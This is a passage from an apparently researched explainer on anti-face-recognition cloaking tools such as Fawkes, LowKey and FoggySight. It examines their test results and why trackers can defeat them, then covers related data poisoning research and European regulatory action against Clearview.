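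LowKey also alters photos visibly. Cherepanova and colleagues, who developed it, say that Fawkes adds marks that look like moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changes the texture of the skin and adds spots. They tried a gentler version of LowKey by raising the penalty on visible change from 0.05 to 0.08, but this made it less effective. The rate at which Amazon's system found a correct match in its top 50 results rose from 2.4 to 17.2 per cent, and the rate at which Azure's closest match was correct rose from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. They suspected that fooling good systems requires visible changes.

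Lagogiannis and colleagues accepted this in AuraMask (2026) and deliberately made the change visible. Their tool trains a network to imitate popular Instagram filters while moving the photo in feature space. They showed 630 people an original photo next to an altered one and asked how acceptable the altered one was. A black-and-white filter called Moon scored significantly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey in each of two rounds. LowKey's pictures were the closest to the originals by the usual similarity measures but among the least acceptable to participants. People seem to mind a blemish on a face much more than a change of colour across the whole picture, and neither DSSIM nor LPIPS reflects that preference well.

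The participants rated pictures of strangers, so they might have been stricter about pictures of themselves. They also saw only the weaker version of the filters, which Lagogiannis and colleagues had trained against a single extractor. The stronger version sometimes changes the shape of the nose or adds ghostly shapes around the person, and the study did not test whether people would accept these changes.

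### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on public extractors are poor for Fawkes and mixed for LowKey, and newer tools do better. Lagogiannis and colleagues checked how often three extractors still matched an altered photo to its own original:

| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, low | 99.3% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Fawkes, high | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
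| AuraMask Moon, trained on ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| AuraMask Moon, trained on ArcFace and VGGFace | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

LowKey's 97.4 per cent on ArcFace comes from matching altered photos to their own originals. This is a harder test for an alteration than matching different photos of the same person, which already lie some distance apart. The figure therefore does not necessarily contradict the 2021 results, in which LowKey defeated several extractors trained by the ArcFace method. When Lagogiannis and colleagues compared different photos of the same person, LowKey did about as well as their own stronger filters, and Fawkes did worse than both.

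The last two rows show the transfer problem again. The filter trained on one extractor almost completely defeats that extractor but hardly affects VGGFace. Adding a second extractor to the training also lowered the match rate on Facenet, which neither version had trained on. All three extractors date from 2015 to 2019, so these results don't show how well the filters would work against systems companies sell in 2026.

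AuraMask's trained filters are public, so a tracker could adapt to them as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to Fawkes. Even without training a model, the tracker could run a clean photo of Alice through the same filter before searching. Lagogiannis and colleagues found that protection drops when both photos have the same filter, and that more of it remains when the filters differ. They suggest that users could pick from a large and growing set of filters, but say the security of this idea still needs testing.

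*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which computes one pattern per person and adds it to all their photos. From a single photo, it generates eight synthetic pictures of the user in different poses and lighting. It then searches for a pattern that moves all eight towards a dissimilar face and away from the most similar one. Most pixel values can change by up to 8/255, but those around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail can change by up to 32/255.

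With FaceCloak, the closest match was the wrong person for 81 to 88 per cent of photos, averaged over six extractors. The best earlier tools of this kind achieved this for about 80 per cent of photos in one of the two test collections and 65 to 68 per cent in the other. But these tests searched for an altered photo among clean photos of the same person and others, the reverse of what Fawkes was built for. The results apply to someone who posts an altered photo under a false name when a database already holds unaltered photos of them. They don't measure how often a street camera's picture would match a database of altered photos.

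Using one pattern for all photos saves time but makes the cloak easier to detect and remove, which is partly why Shan and colleagues computed a separate cloak for each photo. If a hundred photos of Alice contain the same pattern, a tracker could try to estimate it by averaging the photos and then subtract it.

Identity can also survive in the feature vector of a cloaked photo. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds a person's face from a leaked feature vector. Even when the vectors came from photos cloaked with Fawkes at its middle setting, MobileFace, another recogniser, matched many of the rebuilt faces to the right person.

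Image generators may be the biggest threat to cloaks, because they can clean a photo without any knowledge of the tool that altered it. A tracker wouldn't have to collect examples of cloaks first, so even a tool with a secret setting for each user would be exposed. This method is called purification, and AVATAR uses diffusion models to apply it to unlearnable images. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025), ready-made diffusion models effectively remove adversarial noise, an effect the paper's own method tries to weaken. That finding is about adversarial noise in general, and a direct test on Fawkes and LowKey would be stronger evidence. The extractor must also still match the restored face to Alice, which isn't guaranteed if the generator invents details.

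## Why a photo cannot be protected again after it has been scraped

A tracker can try an image generator released this year on a photo that Alice cloaked in 2020, and she can't go back and strengthen the cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built their 2021 case against cloaking on this order of events. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a tracker has copied a photo, the user can no longer change the alteration in that copy.
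2. Faces change slowly, so the copy stays useful for years.
3. The tracker chooses a recognition model after collecting the photo, and can replace the model at any time.
4. Recognition models keep changing.
5. An alteration therefore has to defeat every model the tracker might use, for as long as the user still looks like the photo.

If this is right, it applies to any cloaking tool, including one that defeats every extractor in use at its release. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that such tools can leave people worse off. Someone who would otherwise never have put photos online may do so because they trust the cloak, and the tracker will still have those photos when the cloak stops working.

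### Who moves last

Security researchers often describe an attack as a game, with rules for when each side moves and how it wins. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues define a static game in which each side moves once. The user alters a set of labelled photos and gives them to the tracker, which trains a model on them. The model then receives a new, unaltered photo of the user. The user wins if the model gives the wrong name and the alterations are small enough to satisfy an "oracle", an imaginary judge who compares the altered photos with the originals.

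Most of the 2020 Fawkes experiments fit these rules. The researchers cloaked a person's photos, built the tracker's model once and counted its mistakes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that real trackers keep scraping photos as users post them, so they also define a dynamic game with many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, altered with whatever tool is available at the time, and the tracker adds them to everything it collected earlier. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, and the tracker can train on all or any part of its collection.

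The tracker can defeat the protection simply by using only part of the collection. Suppose Alice posts photos with one tool in 2020 and switches to a better one in 2022. In 2023, the tracker gets a model that resists the 2020 tool but not the newer one. It then matches street-camera pictures against only her 2020 photos. If Alice switches to an even better tool in 2024, it won't protect the 2020 photos, which still show what she looks like.

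This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that cloaking leads to an arms race, in which each side answers the other's latest improvement. A 2021 University of Chicago news item had described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes developers and Microsoft Azure. That description fits photos that nobody has posted yet, since the developers can update the program, but only the tracker can still adapt once it has a photo.

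The order reverses if the user alters the picture that gets identified, for example by wearing printed glasses in front of a camera. The tracker must then settle on a model first, and the wearer can choose new glasses once the old pair stops working. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that evasion favours the user for this reason. But Wenger and colleagues describe evasion as one-time protection. If the operator adds query pictures to the reference database, the tracker can use a later model to try again to identify a stored picture of Alice in her glasses.

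### Tests on other extractors

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested three versions of cloaking against seven extractors. The tracker's only countermeasure was to use a different extractor.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | works (its surrogate) | works | works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | works | works |
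| Celeb1M | fails | works (its surrogate) | works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | fails | fails | works |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (January 2021) | fails | fails | fails |

"Works" here means that the cloaks clearly raised the error rate, by varying amounts. With Celeb1M, the extractor that Fawkes 1.0 used as its surrogate, the system failed to identify the user in any new picture. The researchers found the same pattern on more than 11,000 PubFig pictures of 150 celebrities.

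CLIP is a general model from OpenAI that learnt to match pictures with text, and nobody had designed it for face recognition. Without further training it correctly identified 83 per cent of ordinary FaceScrub photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained it further on two face collections, which raised this to over 95 per cent but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. They then mixed the parameters of the two versions:

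θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP

The mixture identified 92 per cent of ordinary photos. When the user had protected their stored photos with LowKey, the mixture still identified 84 per cent of new photos. LowKey doubled the error rate, from 8 to 16 per cent, but that is too little protection for a user to rely on.

These results are weaker evidence about the future than they appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 failed even on extractors that predated it. So the tests mainly show that cloaks fail on extractors that differ from their surrogates, not that a working cloak becomes less effective over time. The CLIP result also depends on the mixing step. A tracker who had never heard of LowKey might well have preferred the version with over 95 per cent accuracy, which was much easier to fool. But researchers had published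 the mixing method as a general way to improve models' performance on unfamiliar pictures, so a tracker might have used it anyway for blurry camera images.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly with ordinary objects, because many ImageNet models of different ages are public. They imagined a user in 2015 who altered pictures to fool four good models of the day: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. With changes of up to 16/255 to each pixel value, the share of pictures for which the four models together had the right answer among their top five guesses fell from 93 per cent to zero. The researchers then showed the same altered pictures to 14 other models, published between December 2015 and October 2020. These are some of the results for the models' first guesses:

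| Model | Published | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

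The alterations clearly lost much of their effect over five years, but they still lowered the 2020 vision transformer's accuracy by 26 percentage points, or 11 if we count its top five guesses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore overstate the decline when they call the alterations "near-ineffective" on later models. The decline was also uneven, since the model from May 2019 did much worse than the one from a year earlier. The pixel limit was twice the 8/255 common in work on unlearnable examples, which should have helped the alterations last. The researchers tested evasion, altering the pictures that the models had to classify, but the results are still relevant to cloaks, which also have to keep working when the model changes.

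The researchers also tested a user who switches to a newer version of Fawkes. They altered half of a person's stored photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with Fawkes 1.0, then used Celeb1M as the tracker's extractor. The system never recognised the person when all the photos were altered with Fawkes 1.0, but with the mixture it failed on only 6 per cent of new pictures.

In the earlier two-number example, suppose the newer cloaks move half of Alice's photos to (6, 5), while the old cloaks barely work on this extractor and leave the other half near (0.5, 0.4). A camera picture at (0.3, 0.2) is 7.45 from the first group but only 0.28 from the second. A nearest-neighbour lookup needs just one close match, so the well-protected half doesn't help her.

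Even a large number of cloaked photos can't stop a computer from identifying someone if the older cloaks have stopped working. UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* had said at Fawkes's launch that with enough cloaked photos in circulation, a computer would be unable to identify a person even from an unaltered picture. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, and those who had posted photos cloaked with the original version couldn't regain their protection by installing the update.

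### Do the premises hold?

A user can't alter or delete a scraped copy of a photo. If Alice deletes the photo from her own account, the tracker still has its copy on disk.

How long a scraped photo stays useful to a tracker depends on the person's age. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research from 2010 which found that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. An adult's cloak therefore has to last at least a decade. Children's faces change much faster, so their photos should become less useful sooner. But most people keep posting, and every new photo gives a tracker a more recent picture of them.

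The tracker can choose a model later only if it keeps the photos. A company that deleted the photos and stored only their feature vectors couldn't run a new extractor on the photos, and vectors from two different extractors aren't comparable. This limit is unlikely to protect anyone from Clearview, which shows its customers the matching photos and so presumably keeps them.

A tracker might also keep the photos but never process them again, though cost is unlikely to be the reason. Suppose a rented graphics processor handles 1,000 faces a second and costs 2 dollars an hour (both figures are invented but plausible). Running a new extractor on 70 billion photos would then take 100 processors about eight days and cost about 39,000 dollars. A company that sells face search to governments could afford even ten times that.

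Smaller trackers are more likely to leave old data alone. Someone who downloads an extractor, builds a database of classmates and never updates it is playing close to the static game, so a cloak that works on that extractor will keep working. But if they rent a cloud service instead, the provider may switch them to a new model without being asked.

Finally, recognition models must change in a way that makes a given cloak fail. The ImageNet results suggest that this doesn't happen with every new model, but one such model is enough to expose Alice. If only one new extractor in ten resisted her cloak, and each were an independent draw, her chance of fooling 20 in a row would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Real extractors resemble one another, so the true chance may be higher, but it still falls as models accumulate. Even if the cloak worked against the tracker's next model, she might not be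 safe again, because the tracker might already have stored a street-camera picture of her under her name.

The argument holds for a large tracker that keeps photos and updates its models, the kind Fawkes was meant to stop. It doesn't show how soon a particular cloak will fail.

### Secret settings

Fawkes 1.0 added randomness by varying which models the program uses to compute a cloak, according to the release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). This was a small step towards secret per-user settings, which might stop a tracker from training on a tool's output.

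Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained their adapted extractor on photos that included Fawkes 1.0 cloaks for only 50 people, yet it could recognise others who had used the same version. Choosing at random among a few public models hides little from a tracker, who can run the program until they have seen the results of every choice.

Keeping the extractor secret may work better, at least for a while. Wenger's doctoral dissertation, *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (2023), reports that cloaks the team computed on a private extractor, which Microsoft had never seen, still worked on Azure after the service changed. This fits the team's view that Microsoft had trained its model on the public version of Fawkes, though that is still an inference about a closed system.

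This finding would be difficult to turn into a tool for the public. Once the developers put a private extractor into a program that anyone can download, trackers can download it too. Training a separate extractor for each user would take a huge number of face photos and a lot of computing. Keeping the extractor secret also doesn't protect users from what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call an oblivious tracker, who knows nothing about cloaks and adopts a better model when one appears.

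### The Fawkes team's answer

In 2020, the Fawkes project page, reproduced in Donestech's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*, described the tool as "100% effective" against the three commercial services the team tested. That text predates the critique and does not address it.

In their 2021 survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger and three other Fawkes developers concede that no existing tool gives lasting protection against systems that keep evolving. They agree that faces hardly change in adulthood, and that a tracker with a protected photo can try to break its protection any number of times.

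Wenger and colleagues still rate tools that corrupt the reference database, including Fawkes and LowKey, as promising for the long term, because a user might consistently corrupt every photo. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis. If a later extractor can recognize a face despite the cloak, it can do so in every cloaked photo. They raise this objection themselves against tools designed to spoil an extractor's training, because a tracker can switch to a newer extractor, but it applies equally to cloaks.

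Wenger's dissertation gives two reasons to use tools that can't guarantee long-term success. The first is economic. Many security tools are designed to make an attack more expensive, not impossible, so that the attacker looks for easier victims. The second is that Fawkes and similar tools were "never meant to be permanent solutions". They are supposed to give people some protection until better technology or regulation arrives.

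The economic reason is sound in principle, but Wenger acknowledges that nobody has estimated how much these tools cost a tracker. The dissertation gives the hypothetical example of a cloak that adds 25 dollars per user, which might change a tracker's decision to scrape. Fawkes seems to add far less. In the invented calculation above, running a new extractor on 100 photos of Alice costs far less than a cent, and the tracker would probably upgrade anyway. Training an adapted extractor costs extra, but the tracker pays once and can then recognise everyone who uses the tool. To impose a cost for each user, the tracker would have to undo the cloak separately for each person, and nobody has built a cloak that reliably forces this.

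Temporary protection can still be worth having. A protester who fears identification next month may not care whether a better model recognises the photo in five years. But for someone hiding from a violent former partner, it is a serious defect that nobody can predict when the protection will end. Even the protester can't find out whether a cloak is working today, because trackers keep their models private. Temporary protection may therefore be unreliable from the start.

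### Can the law do better?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue against the idea that cloaks can provide lasting protection, but their argument doesn't rule out every technical measure, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that people need legislation, not technology, to protect them from face recognition. For example, platforms can make scraping harder, and some tools replace the face in a photo altogether. A photo doesn't need a lasting cloak if trackers never obtain it, and Wenger and colleagues recommend more work on preventing collection.

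But the law, unlike a cloak, can still help after a photo has been scraped. A regulator can order a company to delete a photo that the user posted years ago without any protection. Getting the company to obey is difficult. The Fawkes project page predicted in 2020 that regulation would have "negligible impact" on private organisations, individuals and other states with similar aims. European action against Clearview has since tested that prediction.

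In May 2022, Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.55 million and told it to delete UK residents' images and stop scraping them, as IAPP's *ICO lowers Clearview AI fine to 7.55M GBP* reported. The regulator had first proposed a fine of just over £17 million, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

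Austria's authority found in May 2023 that Clearview was breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It ordered the company to delete the complainant's data but imposed no fine or general ban, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria but a cold shoulder for France*. In September 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview 30.5 million euros, banned its use in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024).

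Clearview's lawyer Jack Mulcaire replied that the company does no business in the Netherlands or the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, according to BTW Media's *Clearview AI faces major fine for illegal database use*. BABL AI's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* reported that by mid-2025 the company had not paid the Dutch fine and a further penalty of up to 5.1 million euros was building up.

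The Austrian privacy group noyb then filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. According to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, noyb accuses the company of ignoring EU enforcement orders. Criminal proceedings could put personal pressure on the executives, unlike a fine that the company refuses to pay.

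The European orders have not stopped Clearview from collecting faces. The company claimed to have more than 50 billion photos in its database at the time of the Dutch fine and more than 60 billion by the time of noyb's complaint.

Legal action may have had more effect on who can use scraped photos. The Dutch regulator has little power over Clearview, an American company, but it can easily fine a Dutch organisation that searches Clearview's database, as it has threatened to do, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. American courts can also enforce rulings against the company more easily. BABL AI notes that Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit for 50 million dollars in 2024, though it still sells its service to American police.

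The EU's AI Act now explicitly prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions took effect in February 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Global Privacy Watchlist*, 2026). The British and Dutch fines predate the ban and are based on data protection law.

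Under the ban, a company covered by the Act can no longer argue that scraping faces is acceptable if it handles the data properly. But it is unclear whether "untargeted" covers someone who collects pictures of named people on a large scale, a question raised on Signal Census, a website about scraping. The ban's wording also concerns creating and expanding databases, so deleting photos that a company already holds is still mainly a matter for the GDPR.

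A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a business with offices or customers in Europe, but it may not deter a company that has left the Dutch fine unpaid, unless European authorities find a way to collect the money.

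## Photos that the user does not control

Even a cloak that defeated every future model would protect only the photos that Alice altered before posting. Friends tag her in group pictures, her employer puts a portrait on its staff page, and a newspaper may print her name under a photo. She may also have years of older pictures online. Shan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that users are unlikely to control all their photos, and that Fawkes depends on users cloaking most of them. They advised users to remove their name tags from friends' photos and to ask websites to delete pictures under privacy laws such as the "right to be forgotten".

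Removing a tag helps less than it seems to. A tracker might still identify the person by comparing the friend lists of the people around her in the photo. If it copied the photo before the tag was removed, it already has her name.

### What one clean photo does

In the worked example of Fawkes, Alice's cloaked photos lay near (6, 5) and Ben's at (2, 1), so the system took a street camera's picture of Alice at (0.3, 0.2) for Ben. Now suppose a friend posts one ordinary photo of her, whose features lie at (0, 0). Its distance from the camera picture is

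√(0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36

Ben is still 1.88 away, so a nearest-neighbour lookup answers "Alice". It doesn't matter whether she has ten cloaked photos online or ten thousand.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found the same effect with real photos. A single unaltered picture among a person's altered ones greatly reduced protection. Their other tests assumed that the user had altered every stored photo, and the tools did badly even then.

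Shan and colleagues had measured a more gradual decline. They trained a classifier on FaceScrub, using the same extractor that had produced the cloaks, and mixed uncloaked photos of the user into the training data. When more than 15 per cent of the user's photos were uncloaked, the protection rate fell below 39 per cent.

The matching method explains much of the difference. A lookup needs only one close photo, while a classifier has to find a rule that fits all the photos with the same label. A system that averages each person's stored vectors can serve as a crude stand-in for a classifier. With nine cloaked photos at (6, 5) and one clean photo at (0, 0), Alice's average is (5.4, 4.5). That is 6.67 from the camera picture, so the system still misidentifies her as Ben. More than 71 per cent of her photos would have to be clean for her average to be closer to the camera picture than Ben's.

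A trained classifier is more flexible than an average, which is probably why 15 per cent was enough in the experiment. Shan and colleagues suggest that it might assign Alice both regions of feature space, and perhaps everything between them. It might also ignore the features that the cloak changed and use those that her clean and cloaked photos share.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared the three methods when all of the user's photos had been altered by Fawkes 1.0 or LowKey. The system failed on at least 93 per cent of new pictures when the tracker trained only a single layer on top of a frozen extractor, and on 73 to 77 per cent when the tracker used a lookup or retrained the whole network. The single trained layer, which most of the 2020 Fawkes experiments used, was the easiest to fool.

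In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) also tested a lookup, with 50 photos of each of 19 people. When users altered all their stored photos, the 100 closest matches included the right person only about 10 per cent of the time. When users could alter only three quarters of their stored photos, the right person appeared far more often.

Mixed collections also help the tracker train better models. When someone has both cloaked and clean photos under the same name, those photos can train an extractor to ignore the cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a tracker could therefore end up with a cloak-resistant model without trying to build one.

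### Posting more cloaked photos

The Fawkes team's simplest remedy was to post large numbers of cloaked photos online. In 2020, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was too late for a tool like Fawkes because the company already had billions of images. Ben Zhao, a co-author of the Fawkes paper, replied in the UChicago CS news release that those images were spread across many millions of people and each user's cloaked photos would outnumber the older ones over time. Shan said in the same release that Fawkes still works when cloaked images outnumber uncloaked ones.

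The team's own measurements contradict this. When 15 per cent of the photos were clean, the classifier recognised the user in about 60 per cent of test photos, even though cloaked photos outnumbered clean ones by nearly six to one. Someone with 30 clean photos online would need 170 cloaked ones to bring recognition down to that level. Flooding achieves nothing against a lookup, because the clean photo in the example stays 0.36 from the camera picture.

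Flooding can also backfire, because it gives the tracker 170 more pictures that a later model may be able to read. Detecting cloaks has turned out to be easy, and a tracker who can do it can discard all the cloaked photos and keep the 30 clean ones.

### A second account

Shan and colleagues also proposed that the user run a second account, which they call a Sybil account. It contains pictures of someone else, which the user can take from public sources, get from a friend or generate with software. Fawkes alters each picture *x*_C so that its features match those of a real, uncloaked photo *x* of the user:

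minimise Dist(*f*(*x*_C + δ), *f*(*x*)), subject to the usual limit on visible change

This reverses cloaking by moving a stranger's photos towards Alice's real features rather than moving her photos away from them. Suppose the account is in the name of "Sam" and one of its pictures lands at (0.2, 0.1). The street camera's picture is 0.14 from Sam's picture and 0.36 from Alice's clean photo, so a lookup now returns "Sam". But a second camera picture at (−0.1, 0) would be 0.10 from Alice's clean photo and 0.32 from Sam's picture, and the system would identify her. The Sybil pictures therefore have to surround her real features quite densely.

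In tests with a trained classifier, one Sybil account kept protection above 87 per cent as long as less than 31 per cent of the user's original photos had leaked. Doubling the number of Sybil pictures raised protection by another 5.5 per cent. These results assume that the user knows the tracker's extractor. The researchers also computed Sybil pictures on four candidate extractors together. When the tracker used one of the four, average protection stayed above 65 per cent. They did not report results for an extractor outside the four.

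The method requires the user to maintain a convincing second identity that the tracker scrapes but does not connect with her. It also works only if the tracker looks at just the closest match, because her clean photo would still be near the top of any list of candidates. Someone who reads the list can compare the faces and see that Sam is a different person.

### Decoys from volunteers

FoggySight turns the Sybil idea into a collective scheme. Volunteers, called protectors, alter photos of themselves so that the features are close to those of the person they want to protect, and post these decoys under their own names. A search for the protected person returns decoys of many different people, which crowd the older clean photos out of the top results. The protected person doesn't have to delete or alter anything.

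For each decoy, the program picks a target point *v* in feature space and solves

minimise *D*(*f*(*x* + δ), *v*), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where *x* is the protector's photo and *D* is the squared distance between feature vectors after scaling both to length 1. The choice of *v* matters a great deal. When all the protectors aimed at one photo of the protected person, that person was still the closest match in 80 to 90 per cent of searches. When each decoy aimed at a randomly chosen photo, the figure fell to about 20 per cent. Aiming at the average of the person's photos left them as the closest match more often, but pushed their photos out of long lists of results with fewer decoys.

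If the protectors have the tracker's model, they need two to four decoys for every clean photo. To test protection without that model, Evtimov and colleagues computed decoys on two public networks and tried them on Microsoft's Azure service. Azure identified the protected person less than 10 per cent of the time, but only with 36 decoys per clean photo and much larger pixel changes. They set ε, the limit on the change to each pixel value, at half the standard deviation of the pixel values. If that standard deviation is 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, each value could change by up to 32, four times the usual limit of 8.

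At that rate, someone with 50 scraped photos needs 1,800 decoys. If everyone in the scheme both gives and receives protection, an average member with 50 clean photos has to post 1,800 altered pictures of themselves, which is more than most people post in a decade.

The protectors also take a risk. If one of them supplies most of the decoys for a protected person, searches will keep returning that protector's name, and whoever is looking for the protected person may go after the protector instead. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want the decoys spread evenly over many people, which requires coordination. A social media company could coordinate this, but only for photos on its own site. Volunteers could do it through a browser extension, though some might run outdated software or deliberately choose the wrong targets. Protectors also need feature vectors of the protected person, from which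 others may be able to reconstruct that person's face.

Evtimov and colleagues describe the result as plausible deniability about who is in a picture, and say it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found. They leave open whether a tracker could filter out the decoys. Detectors later succeeded in identifying images altered by Fawkes and LowKey, which suggests that a tracker could, because decoys are made in much the same way.

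### Photos from before 2020

A tracker can avoid cloaks and decoys by matching new pictures only against photos posted before the tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people. Clearview wouldn't have to work out when people posted their photos, because the images it held in January 2020 predate the Fawkes program, released that July. None of them can contain a Fawkes cloak.

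This matters less for people who were children in 2020, because their faces have changed more since then. Cloaks could still help both them and adults whose faces were never online under their names, if friends and schools don't post uncloaked photos of them.

Newer tools make it easier to protect every future photo but can't protect photos already posted. *Protego* (2025) describes a tool that learns a reusable pattern from a small set of a user's pictures and fits it to any later photo of the same face. In principle, a friend's phone could apply Alice's pattern too, but someone still has to apply it before posting. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) points out that a cloak meant for evasion protects only the image that carries it and leaves the person's other photos usable.

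### Mixing clean and altered training data

Availability poisoning has a similar weakness, but here the share that matters is that of the whole training set, not of one person's photos. Fowl and colleagues tested this by training one network on a small clean part of a dataset and another on the same clean part plus the rest in altered form. The figures are percentage accuracy on normal test images:

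| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with altered rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with altered rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

A network trained only on altered CIFAR-10 pictures reached 6.25 per cent accuracy on ordinary test pictures. When 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were clean, it reached 85.34 per cent. Clean pictures of cats lack the planted shortcut that gives the right answer on altered ones, so the loss on them stays high until the network learns what cats look like. It needs the same knowledge to classify ordinary test pictures.

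The altered 90 per cent of the pictures added about three points to the result from the clean 10 per cent alone. Unaltered, the same 45,000 pictures would have added about 12 points. The alteration therefore removed roughly three quarters of their value, but it didn't make the clean pictures less useful.

Later work mostly agrees. According to Liu and colleagues, unlearnable examples inherently can't lower accuracy much when only part of the data is altered. Li and colleagues found that adding altered pictures to clean ones usually raises accuracy slightly, but their own method, BAIT, slightly lowered it when 10 to 30 per cent of the data was altered. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents noise meant to keep the model from learning effectively anything from the altered pictures, so that accuracy stays as close as possible to that of training on the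 clean ones alone.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, did find a way to harm a model that also trains on clean data. They argue that the usual objective works against itself in this case, because the tracker's training lowers the loss on clean pictures while the poisoner tries to raise it on others of the same kind. Their method instead starts by building a bad model. It gives random wrong labels to the pictures that the owner controls and trains a network on these together with some clean pictures. It then restores the correct labels and looks for pixel changes that make training on the mixture follow the same path. At each step *t*, it minimises

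‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θ′ₜ‖²

where θ′ stands for the parameters of the bad model and θ for those of a model trained on the altered pictures and the clean ones. The denominator keeps the measure useful late in training, when the parameters barely move.

These are the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on clean data reached 94.2 per cent:

| Share of data altered | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 25/255 |
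|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 78.0% | 60.2% |

With 80 per cent of the data altered at the largest limit, accuracy was 60.2 per cent. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, training on only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 gave about 88 per cent. The training settings differ, but a gap of nearly 28 points strongly suggests that the altered pictures damaged what the network learned from the clean ones. With the same share altered, seven older methods left accuracy between 86.4 and 93.8 per cent.

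The method needs pixel changes of up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full range and three times the usual limit. At 8/255, it did little harm. It also needs at least 40 per cent of the training data, which a large photo site might supply but one person can't.

A tracker who suspects this kind of poisoning can train a separate model on each source of pictures and test each model on clean images. The model trained on the poisoned source does very badly, and Yu and Sakuma identified that source every time. The tracker has to do the extra training and discard the poisoned source's pictures, but can still build a working model from the other sources.

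## What it takes to use these tools

Anyone with a desktop computer can cloak their own photos with Fawkes without knowing any machine learning. Judging whether the cloaks work takes programming skill and information that trackers keep secret. Designing such a tool, or updating it when recognition models change, is research work. Most people who downloaded Fawkes could probably run it but not judge its cloaks or update it.

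### Running the programs

The Fawkes app has a simple interface, as BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) describes. The user selects photos, presses a button and posts the altered copies. It runs on Windows, Mac and Linux. Shan and colleagues estimate about 60 seconds per photo on an ordinary processor, so 50 photos would take about 50 minutes. A graphics processor would be much faster, but the packaged program can't use one, so anyone who wants that speed has to copy the source code, install the required packages, swap one software library for another and start the program by typing a command.

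Fawkes has no phone version. People who take pictures on their phones have to move each one to a computer and cloak it before posting, which BGR considers impractical for anyone who wants to share photos right away. People without a computer can't use the app.

LowKey is available as a web tool, so there is nothing to install, but the user must upload the unaltered photo to someone else's server. Fawkes works on the user's own computer. Both can be slow. Lagogiannis and colleagues say that such tools can take up to 15 minutes. Their own AuraMask filters take one to three seconds, because a network trained in advance alters the photo in a single pass instead of searching for a new alteration each time.

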